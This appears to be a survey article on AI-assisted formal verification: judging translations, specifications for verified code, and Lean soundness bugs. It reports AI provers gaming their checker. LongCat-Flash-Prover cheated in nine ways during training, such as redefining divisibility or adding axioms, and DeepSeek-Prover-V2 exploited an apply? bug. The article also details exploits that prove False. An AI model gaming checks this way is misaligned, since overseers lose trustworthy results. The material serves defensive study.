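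False alarms become a larger share of the rejections as translators improve. With p, t and f defined as before, the share of rejected statements that are really wrong is

(1 − p)(1 − f) / ((1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t))

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 70% of the translations are faithful, 79% of those the judge rejects are unfaithful, but that share falls to 8% if 99% of the translations are faithful.

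Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern when GPT-5.2 judged two newer models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each made one attempt at the 227 statements without tools, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of the translations from each, compared with 20.7% of its own. It rejected 54 of their well-formed translations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to translation errors, and most of the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2 or to textbook statements that were themselves faulty or ambiguous.

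The newer models are clearly much better translators, but their exact error rate is unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own work, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. The evidence that GPT-5.2 was an inconsistent judge is firmer. In nine cases, it graded two translations of the same statement differently even though Lean could prove them equivalent.

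People disagree about these statements too, so one person's approval is not conclusive, although human review is still necessary. In the random sample, each pair of the three human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. On a harder set of rejected translations, they agreed on only 70% to 75%, and Lean confirmed two errors that the majority had missed. One was a missing condition, a ≤ b, without which the statement was false.

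### Checks that Lean can run

A program can catch some translation errors by searching for a counterexample to a statement that is supposed to be true. In the example with the two sets of numbers, it would need to try only the number 2. In the matrix example, it could try the set containing only the zero matrix.

A program can also try to prove that something satisfies the hypotheses. For the swapped bounds above, this means proving

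```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, x > 2 ∧ x < 1
```

Lean can instead prove that no such x exists, which exposes the contradiction. In the problem about repeating words, asking for one word that met the conditions would have exposed the error about period 0.

Short proofs of known facts, sometimes called sanity lemmas, can test a new definition. Suppose an agent defines a function that counts the ways to arrange n people around a table, treating rotations as the same. It can try to prove that the function gives 1 for two people and 2 for three. If the definition mistakenly counts rotations as different, the function gives 2 and 6, and the proofs fail.

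Like ordinary tests, these checks examine only some consequences of the statement. The incomplete olympiad problem would pass all of them, because triangles that satisfy its hypotheses exist and its inequality is true, so there is no counterexample to find. Only a comparison with the original question reveals that half of the question is missing.

A counterexample is also harder to interpret when an agent is checking its own reasoning. It shows that the formal statement is false, but the translation may still be faithful, because the agent's original claim may be false too. The harness should check the counterexample against the original wording before attributing the error to the translation.

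### Open problems and the statements people read

An error in formalizing an open problem can make an easy proof look like a discovery. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic, proved the formal version of Erdős Problem 124 without human help. That version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. There were also errors in the formal versions of Problem 56, which lacked some hypotheses, and Problem 480, which required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

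The proof of Problem 124 was valid, so a better proof checker would not have helped. A surprisingly short proof of a famous problem is a good reason to reread the formal statement. Provers can therefore help find errors in collections of open problems, as long as someone examines the easy successes before announcing them.

One precaution is to settle the statement before anyone tries to prove it. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, recommends challenge files, which contain the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. A separate program can then confirm that a submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, offers a similar template, which keeps the theorem statements in their own folder and checks the proofs against them. These checks prevent a prover from changing the theorem, as MAGENTA's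 prover did when it replaced a six with a seven. Rute also points out that they don't help if the challenge file is wrong.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, includes the construction of a non-sofic group, which settled a central question in group theory, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. The written account is 249 pages long, and all ten results have Lean proofs.

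According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026), an IT company's review of the release, one file lists twelve main theorems with their Lean names, locations and the axioms they use. The repository also includes challenge files for rechecking the proofs. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI proved can therefore start with twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that each statement matches the open problem. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed" at publication, which suggests that AI agents had done the reviewing up to then.

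Twelve statements may still take a long time to read. A theorem that a certain group is not sofic can fit on one line, but its meaning depends on the definition of "sofic", and an error in that definition would change the theorem without changing the line. The reader has to trace each unfamiliar term to a definition that other people have examined. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers noted that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Lean's main library.

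Famous problems at least attract readers who may check the formal statement. Timothy Chow argued in the same discussion that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is considerably harder to check, because the average referee will struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the text. An agent's intermediate claims are similarly hard to check, because they are specific to one task, there may be hundreds of them, and usually nobody else has formalised them.

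### Rules and policies

An agent may need to apply the rules of a company or public body, such as who can claim a refund or which vehicles need a permit. A translator can turn these rules into logic, and a program called a solver can then check whether an answer follows from the translated rules. Like the kernel's result, the solver's result applies only to the translation.

Suppose a company's policy reads, "Employees may work from home on Fridays with a manager's approval." There are at least two ways to translate it:

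- Friday and approval → allowed
- Friday and approval ↔ allowed

An employee with approval asks whether she can work from home on a Tuesday. The rule does not settle the question if it is written with the one-way arrow, but with the two-way arrow the solver proves that she cannot. Both translations are reasonable readings of the sentence, so logical checking cannot show which one was meant. Someone responsible for the policy has to decide that, and the agent should report when the rule leaves a case unsettled.

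In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a check that needs no reference translation. A language model translates a rule into logic, back into ordinary language, and then into logic again. A formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the system tries to identify the step that went wrong and repair it. They evaluate the method on the Texas legal codes for transportation and for parks and wildlife.

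The two logical versions can match even when both are wrong, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the translation is correct. Suppose the first translation of the company policy leaves out the manager's approval. Translating it accurately back into words gives "Employees may work from home on Fridays," and translating that sentence accurately into logic gives the same incomplete rule. A person who compared the sentence with the original policy would notice the missing approval, even without knowing any logic. The harness should therefore show the sentence to the user as well as check the formulas against each other.

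## Proofs about programs

To prove a program correct, one needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It usually has two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the input, for example that a list to be averaged is not empty. The postcondition states what must then be true of the output. If P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition, the notation

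{P} C {Q}

means that whenever the input satisfies P and C finishes, the output satisfies Q.

### Specifying a sorting function

Here is a sorting function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The line beginning with `ensures` is the postcondition, which requires that no element of the output is larger than one that comes after it.

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
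  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, and Dafny accepts it. The proof is valid because an empty list has no elements out of order. The specification lacks the condition that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs, so for the input [3, 1, 3] the output must now be [1, 3, 3]. Comparing only which values occur would let [1, 3] pass. With the extra line, Dafny rejects the empty list.

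A program that really sorts might take the elements of `a` one at a time and insert each into its place in `b`. To prove that this works for lists of any length, the verifier needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. Here the invariant is that `b` is sorted and is a rearrangement of the first i elements of `a`, where i counts the elements inserted so far. The verifier checks three things:

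1. Before the first pass, i is 0 and `b` is empty, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds before a pass, inserting the next element in the right place keeps it true.
3. When the loop ends, i equals the length of `a`, so `b` is a sorted rearrangement of the whole input.

Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that programmers often have to supply the invariants themselves, and that most have never learned the logic this requires. Language models are well suited to writing invariants because a wrong one only makes the verifier reject the program. A wrong postcondition is more dangerous, since the verifier may accept a program that does the wrong thing.

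### How models write verified code

Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus turn the code and its specification into logical formulas, which an automatic prover called an SMT solver tries to prove. If it fails, the harness returns the error to the model, which revises the code or adds annotations. In Lean, an agent can write the proof itself for the kernel to check. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) points out that a solver is faster but leaves the agent with no recourse if the solver runs out of time.

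Some systems divide the work among several agents. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes VCG, in which one agent splits the task into components and a second writes a Dafny specification for each. A third writes the code, and a fourth repairs it until Dafny accepts the proof. Dafny then compiles the result to Python or Rust.

### Which part is hardest

Benchmarks differ in how much of this work the model has to do. In the vericoding benchmark, the model is given a specification and has to write the code and the proof. According to *can we secure ai with formal methods november december 2025* (2025), general-purpose models succeeded on 82% of its Dafny tasks, 44% of its Verus tasks and 27% of its Lean tasks. The task sets differ, so these rates can't be used to rank the languages. They are probably also out of date, because the success rate for proving Dafny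 programs supplied to the model had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Two benchmarks in Lean, *VERINA* (2025) and *CLEVER* (2025), also require the model to write the specification, and score the parts separately. VERINA evaluates a generated specification with both proofs and tests, because proof attempts are often inconclusive. CLEVER requires a proof that the specification is equivalent to a reference written by a person, and then a proof that the model's code satisfies the reference. In the original tests, models completed the whole sequence on at most 1 of 161 problems.

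In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reran CLEVER with three newer agents. The table shows how many problems each agent succeeded on. The first two results columns exclude problems the researchers found faulty.

| Agent | Code proved against a sound reference | Whole task, with a valid specification of its own | Whole task, by CLEVER's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 70 of 78 | 151 of 157 | 55 of 161 |
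| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 72 of 78 | 142 of 157 | 56 of 161 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 53 of 78 | 118 of 157 | 35 of 161 |

The gap between the last two columns comes mostly from the references. In its first run, Claude failed to prove 102 of its 161 specifications equivalent to the reference, but only four of those attempts ran out of time. It attributed 66 failures to an error in the reference and 22 to a different but reasonable reading of the task. Sosso and colleagues eventually listed 80 flawed references, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Fifteen of the flawed references used "P and Q" where the task called for "if P, then Q". Solving two other problems would require settling open conjectures in mathematics.

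The middle column needs some caution because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's results. Claude also proved its code correct against 34 of the flawed references, so the proofs did not expose the errors in those references.

For short functions, then, writing the specification is now harder than writing the proof. On competition problems, models still rarely complete the whole task. Vempaty and colleagues cite an end-to-end success rate of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark of verified Rust code. VCG reached 7.8% on the same problems with Claude Opus 4.7 and a different budget. These rates do not show which part of the task failed.

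### How often specifications are weak

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 13,716 Verus files that five models had written for 762 tasks. For the files that Verus accepted, they checked whether the specification was trivial, tested it on known right and wrong outputs, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference. Only 42.3% of these files went through all three checks without being flagged.

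One flawed specification was for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. It required the output to have the minimum length but didn't require it to be one of the lists in the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the answer [9] would satisfy the specification. The same kind of omission let the sorting function return an empty list.

The other 57.7% were not all wrong, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ, and some of the references were faulty. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and labelled 36 as probably defective. When they restored a missing guarantee in one of them, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version. The tests alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted files, which is a more cautious estimate of how many were wrong.

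A similar study, *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), found that 191 of 527 well-formed specifications written by GPT-5.3 Codex (36%) disagreed with at least one test case. When the same model judged them, it approved 49 of the 191.

In the most extreme case, the specification is missing. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another group's method, which has a model write a program in Dafny before converting it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The method's example prompt had none either, so the models were following instructions. For these programs, acceptance showed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. VCG requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks.

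A specification can also restate what the code does instead of what it should do. Suppose a sorting function drops duplicates by mistake. A model that reads the code may specify that the output contains each input value once, and the proof will succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs together with the requirements. Only about a quarter of the programs received a well-formed specification that matched the requirement. When a specification would have let the faulty program pass, it was more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. An agent that writes both a patch and its test can make the same kind of error. The remedy in both cases is probably to write the specification or test from the request, before the model sees any code.

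### Real bugs as proof tasks

Most of these benchmarks use short, self-contained functions. Ma and colleagues turned all 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified into proof tasks. One report concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, which cut off part of some histograms. Agents prepared the task as follows, with access to the known fix and the tests:

1. They wrote a specification for the corrected code. The box around the plot must contain every point, and each side of the box must touch one. Without the second condition, an enormous box would satisfy the specification.
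2. They wrote axioms, which are assumptions about existing functions that the fix calls but does not change. Here, one function must return all the points in order when sampling is off.
3. They rewrote the fixed code in a verifier's language and proved that it satisfied the specification. They also confirmed that the faulty code did not.
4. They tried to break the result. Small changes to the fixed code had to make the proof fail, for example, and language models searched for wrong programs that would still pass.

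Ma and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the bug reports with different kinds of help. Ranges in the table cover the verifiers Nagini, Velvet and plain Lean.

| What the agent had besides the bug report and the code | Tasks solved, by the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write and verify its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
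| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

Giving the agent a correct specification raised its score by about 10 points, of which about 3 could come from learning where to make the change. Writing its own specification gave the agent no clear benefit, even though it nearly always verified its code against that specification. When Ma and colleagues had the model write specifications as a separate exercise, only 56% passed an audit by language models. The most common fault was that the specification covered only some of the functions the fix needed, so an agent could prove that its code met the whole specification and still leave the bug in place.

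The study also adds to the evidence that tests miss errors. An auditing model wrote new tests to distinguish the unaided agent's patches from the known fixes. The share of tasks counted as solved then fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, which means nearly a third of the patches that had passed no longer did. Some of the differences between the patches and the known fixes may be harmless, since bug reports often leave details open.

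When the agent received a correct specification in structured English, the score fell from 97.8% on the hidden tests to 80.0% after the audit. With formal specifications, an average of 94.2% passed both the tests and the verifier. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap. But the final checks differed between the two groups, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of formal specifications.

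A proof in this benchmark is supposed to guarantee that the corresponding Python patch fixes the bug. According to Ma and colleagues, that guarantee assumes that the axioms are true of the existing functions and that the patch behaves like the code the verifier checked. They tested both assumptions by running code on many generated inputs and by having language models look for counterexamples, but they did not prove either.

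### A verified library with bugs around it

Ten agents built lean-zip, a library for compressing files, and proved it correct in Lean without human help. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy that theorem too, but the agents also proved other properties of the compression method.

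In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent fuzz the library, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Nobody had told the agent that the code was verified. It found two bugs in about 106 million runs.

The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file can list a false size of several exabytes for its contents, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

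The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to zero at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write past the end of them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, but it was not in the kernel.

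The fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code, which is strong evidence for the method because compression libraries written in C have had such errors for decades. But users of lean-zip would still have been exposed to both bugs, and they could not have learned of either from the statement that Lean had verified the library.

### Valid proofs about the wrong rules

An agent that has to work out the rules of its environment may get them wrong, and a valid proof based on those rules can then reach a false conclusion. In *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), agents learned unfamiliar games by playing them, wrote the rules in Python and Lean, and proved that a level could not be won within a given budget. One agent proved that winning a level would take at least 20 units, but the true minimum was 19. The proof was valid under the rules the agent had learned, which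 omitted one way of collecting fuel. After the researchers told it only that the level could be won with fewer units, the agent found the missing rule and proved the correct minimum.

Pan and colleagues also planted errors in three such models to see which errors their checks would catch. A certificate here is the data that supports a proof, such as a minimum remaining cost for each position in the game. The audit is a separate check on the wording of the theorems.

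| Planted error | Caught by a Python checker | Caught by Lean with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Mismatch between the Python program and the Lean model | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Theorem that holds only because its conditions are impossible | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or wrong version of the model | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

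The numbers are small, but the zeros for wrong rules are expected, because Lean only checks a proof against the model. Finding a wrong rule in the model requires playing the game.

A proof can still help to locate a wrong rule, because it depends on only some of the rules. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 received a model of a game, with one wrong rule in the model, and had to find a move for which the model and the game differed. On one level, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without a list of the rules the proof used, and in 29 with the list. Telling it which rule was wrong raised this only to 30. On a harder level, the list raised successes from 1 to 3 of 21 runs.

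### Using tests and proofs together

| | Tests | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | The ones someone chose or a program generated | Every input that satisfies the precondition |
| What the check examines | The real program, including its compiler, libraries and runtime | A formal version of the program, with assumptions about the rest |
| What someone must write | Inputs, with expected outputs or a rule for judging them | A complete specification, a proof and any axioms |
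| Typical errors missed | A fault on an input nobody tried | A missing requirement or a false assumption |

Proofs have traditionally taken far more work than tests. In CompCert, a verified compiler for C, the proofs take up eight times as many lines as the compiler. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines that took experts years to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models will make proofs easy enough to produce for ordinary software, and that their hallucinations won't matter because the checker rejects invalid proofs. This is true of hallucinations in the proofs, but the checker doesn't test whether the specifications are right.

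Formal verification is already getting easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

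The project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into specifications that forbid a crash on any input up to a size limit. This avoids much of the difficulty of writing a specification, because "does not crash" means nearly the same for every program. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. However, the proofs do not show that a library returns correct answers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they also apply only to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a model of the processor and operating system.

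Tests can in turn check what a proof assumes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, warn that a model translating a program into a formal language may describe a different program. In one case, Claude had to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, but it essentially reproduced the specification from the original research paper on the general method, which had little to do with etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential testing of the formal version against the real program. This catches some translation errors with little effort but does not prove that the two are equivalent.

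The specification can also be tested before anyone attempts a proof. For the sorting function with the input [3, 1, 3], a good specification accepts [1, 3, 3] and rejects [3, 1, 3], [1, 3] and the empty list. The first version above accepts [1, 3] and the empty list, so a few seconds of testing would have exposed the missing condition.

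## False proofs that the checker accepts

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean can accept a proof that doesn't establish it. Treating a proof checker as an oracle means assuming that f, the share of wrong answers that pass, is zero, which is true for a perfect kernel. But a harness usually relies on the whole Lean system, which reads a file, runs the commands in it, builds proof terms and passes them to the kernel. A fault at any of these stages, or a bug in the kernel, can raise f above zero.

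People usually demonstrate such a fault by proving False, a statement that has no valid proof. Every other statement follows from False, so someone who can prove it can also prove that 0 = 1, or prove both a famous conjecture and its negation.

### Between the file and the theorem

The crudest tricks are in the text of the file, which can use the placeholder `sorry`, add an axiom that states the desired conclusion, or contain a command that makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem. Lean prints at most a warning in these cases, so a harness that checks only for error messages will count the file as a success.

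A prover can also edit the definitions that a theorem depends on, which changes what the theorem means but not its text. As with an unfaithful translation, the checker then accepts a proof of something other than the intended theorem, but in this case the statement was correct when the prover received it.

The front end turns the file into proof terms. It is far larger than the kernel, and a Lean file can extend it with new notation, commands and tactics. These extensions, called metaprograms, run while Lean processes the file, and one could change what the word `theorem` does. The kernel usually catches the bad proofs that front-end bugs produce, but it can't check a theorem that never reaches it, and Lean may still report success.

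Some proofs depend on a long calculation, which the kernel can work through slowly, one logical step at a time. The tactic `native_decide` is much faster. It compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom, so the proof also relies on the compiler being correct. If the compiled code disagrees with the function's logical definition, a prover can combine the two results and derive a contradiction.

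Finally, the kernel can accept a term that has the wrong type. The kernel is also a compiled program, so its results depend on the other software it uses. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), Lean stopped supporting older versions of the library it uses for large numbers because bugs in them could produce incorrect results in rare cases.

### What provers did in training

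In two well-documented cases, AI provers got invalid proofs past Lean without a bug in the kernel. In one, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open-weight prover from 2025, used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, `apply?` could leave a hidden `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, which in combination with another error suppressed the usual warning. Lean then reported success although the theorem had not passed the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that relied on this bug, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems.

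Three cases are too few to show that the model had learned to exploit the bug. But training that rewarded any proof Lean accepted would have rewarded these proofs too, and so encouraged more of them.

The evidence is clearer for LongCat-Flash-Prover, because its developers at the Chinese company Meituan saw the cheating develop. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe a reward that required Lean to accept the file and the theorem to match the original. The model could edit the rest of the file, since long proofs often need extra lemmas. After about 80 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of successful proofs suddenly jumped. The researchers investigated and found nine ways of cheating:

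| Where the model cheated | What it did |
|---|---|
| Text of the file | Replaced the theorem with a trivial one of the same name; stopped Lean early; added an axiom |
| Definitions and assumptions | Added a contradictory assumption; redefined a standard concept; replaced the rule for a relation such as divisibility; changed a definition supplied with the problem |
| Front end | Changed Lean's syntax or commands; marked code as exempt from Lean's safety checks |

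The researchers illustrate these tricks with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. A nonempty set of positive whole numbers contains every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ whenever it contains n, and the task is to prove that it contains every positive whole number. One trick is to redefine divisibility so that every number divides every other. The set must then contain every positive whole number, and the proof takes a few lines. The wording of the theorem stays the same, so a check that compares only the wording will accept the proof.

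To close the loopholes, the researchers wrote a program that parses each file and compares its structure with the original problem's. They then resumed training from step 80 with this check in the reward. The table shows how many of 1,024 training problems each version of the model passed as the researchers added checks.

| Checks applied | Step 100, original reward | Step 96, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
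| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The theorem also matches | 999 | 702 |
| The file also contains no known cheat | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model looked much better by the original standard, solving 97.6% of the problems against 68.6% for the model with the repaired reward. But the new check rejected 713 (71%) of the cheating model's 999 accepted proofs. The model with the repaired reward solved 74% more problems when proofs had to pass all three checks. Training on a weak check therefore produced a worse prover as well as a misleading score, much as training on weak software tests can reward special-casing.

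The model kept cheating after the researchers repaired the reward. The new check still rejected 203 of the 702 proofs (29%) that passed the older checks, perhaps because the model had trained for only 16 steps since the repair. Some of the rejected proofs may have been valid, since a strict rule about what a file may contain can exclude harmless code. The new check may also accept false proofs that cheat in new ways, because the researchers built it from cheats they had already seen.

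### What people found when they looked

Finding a bug in a kernel is harder, but in 2026 people using AI models found many. In March, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq. Such bugs are not new, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious metaprogram in that position already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug created no new means of attack.

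A more serious bug followed within a week. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

The false proof depended on how Lean handles data types that contain other data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary one. If the original type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it, so a term with the wrong type could go undetected there. Lean's front end does check this parameter, so the false proof used a metaprogram to send the declaration straight to the kernel.

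The proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. According to the Lean team's postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda did check the parameter but had an unrelated bug. When a term extracted a component from a structure, nanoda did not verify that the structure was of the right type. The false proof put such a term in a place that the official kernel did not check.

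Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour later.

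The review that followed found more problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists one possible soundness bug and five definite ones, including the two from July.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to a proof of False, which he had found with the company's internal models:

- **Remembered equalities.** The kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. The kernel stored its past results in a way that let it infer a = c from a = b and b = c, even if the direct test of a = c failed. Its answer could therefore depend on the order of earlier questions.
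- **A malformed type.** The kernel has to know whether an expression is a proposition, because it restricts how a proof can extract data from one. For some malformed expressions, it answered "no" when it should have rejected them, so the restriction did not apply.
- **A counter that overflowed.** Lean's runtime counts how many references a program holds to each object. The 32-bit counter could wrap round, as the memory calculation did in the lean-zip case. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could corrupt the kernel's data.

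Lean 4.33.1 closed all three routes on 21 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, describes further defensive checks. It notes that all three exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from an untrusted source but not to those who only compile their own code.

The spurious proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a fault in Lean's function for cutting a piece out of a string, not on a kernel bug. The security company Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review. Its *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the function should return an empty string if the starting position is far beyond the end. The compiled version returned the whole original string. Combining the two results proves that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement,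 including Fermat's theorem, follows from that contradiction.

Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but this proof gave it no more support than a lucky guess would.

### What each defence would catch

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. AXLE, a set of tools for working with Lean proofs, distinguishes cooperative submissions from hostile ones. A cooperative author may make mistakes but isn't trying to fool the checker. It makes sense to treat a prover as hostile if it was trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts, because training can produce the same tricks a hostile author would use, without any intention to deceive.

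For a cooperative submission, the most useful extra check is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem relies on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean normally needs no more than three standard axioms. The list for the Fermat proof contained a fourth, which `native_decide` had added. The command would also reveal an axiom that a prover had added or a proof that relied on `sorry`.

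Lean's list of the axioms a proof depends on is reliable only if Lean records everything the proof used. A discussion on the Lean community's forum, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), concerns an earlier contradiction that came from compiled evaluation. Lean's developers responded by making such evaluation depend on an axiom, which would then appear in the list. Listing axioms doesn't help if the prover has changed a definition, and a kernel bug can allow a proof of False that depends on no axioms.

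Replaying a proof means sending its finished declarations through a fresh kernel, without the metaprograms that ran when Lean first processed the file. This catches anything that a metaprogram added without a proper check. In the 2023 case, the replay tool did not accept the bad proof. But if the kernel has a bug, replaying the proof repeats the error. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the Collatz bug to prove that 0 = 1. The proof's list of axioms was empty, and the replay tool accepted it.

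Comparator is the recommended tool for submissions that may be dishonest. It starts from a trusted challenge file, like those Rute recommends. It processes the submission in a sandbox and exports the finished declarations as plain data, so the submission's code can't interfere with later checks. It then compares the theorem, and the definitions it depends on, with those in the challenge file, so it would detect a redefinition of divisibility. Finally, it confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms and sends it to the kernel. None of LongCat's nine tricks involved a kernel bug, so Comparator should reject them all.

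It is less clear whether Comparator addresses the `apply?` bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite it as an example of a problem Comparator doesn't address, but a program that looks for a finished theorem among the exported declarations should detect if there is no properly checked one.

Comparator can't protect against a kernel bug that survives in the exported proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Collatz bug could be exploited even with Comparator. Of the five definite bugs listed for Lean 4.33.0, two affected people who used Comparator without a second kernel.

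An independent kernel such as nanoda covers part of this gap, because a false proof then has to pass two checkers. The table shows which checks missed the faults and which would have caught them.

| Fault | Got past | Would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered definitions (LongCat) | Lean, a comparison of the theorem's text and the list of axioms | Comparator |
| Compiled string function (Fermat) | Lean's normal check | The list of axioms; Comparator |
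| Kernel bug fixed on 22 July | The kernel, if it ran alongside a malicious metaprogram | Comparator |
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | The list of axioms, replay, Comparator with only the official kernel, and an older nanoda | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Remembered equalities (OpenAI) | The official kernel | nanoda |
| Malformed type (OpenAI) | The official kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
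| Counter overflow (OpenAI) | The official kernel | nanoda |

Two kernels give less protection than their separate error rates suggest. If each independently missed 1% of bad proofs, both would miss only one in 10,000. But an attacker can look for a proof that fools both, as the Collatz proof did. Kernels can also share bugs. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, the lean4lean kernel derives directly from the official one, so it probably has some of the same bugs. It did have the Collatz bug. Its developers are working towards a proof that the kernel is correct, which would be a stronger defence than adding another unproved kernel.

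Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for checkers, makes it easier to catch shared errors. In late November 2026, it had 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel, in Lean 4.35.0, got all 247 right, and nanoda rejected all the invalid ones. The suite now includes a test for the error behind the Collatz disproof, *Test "nested-unused-param"*.

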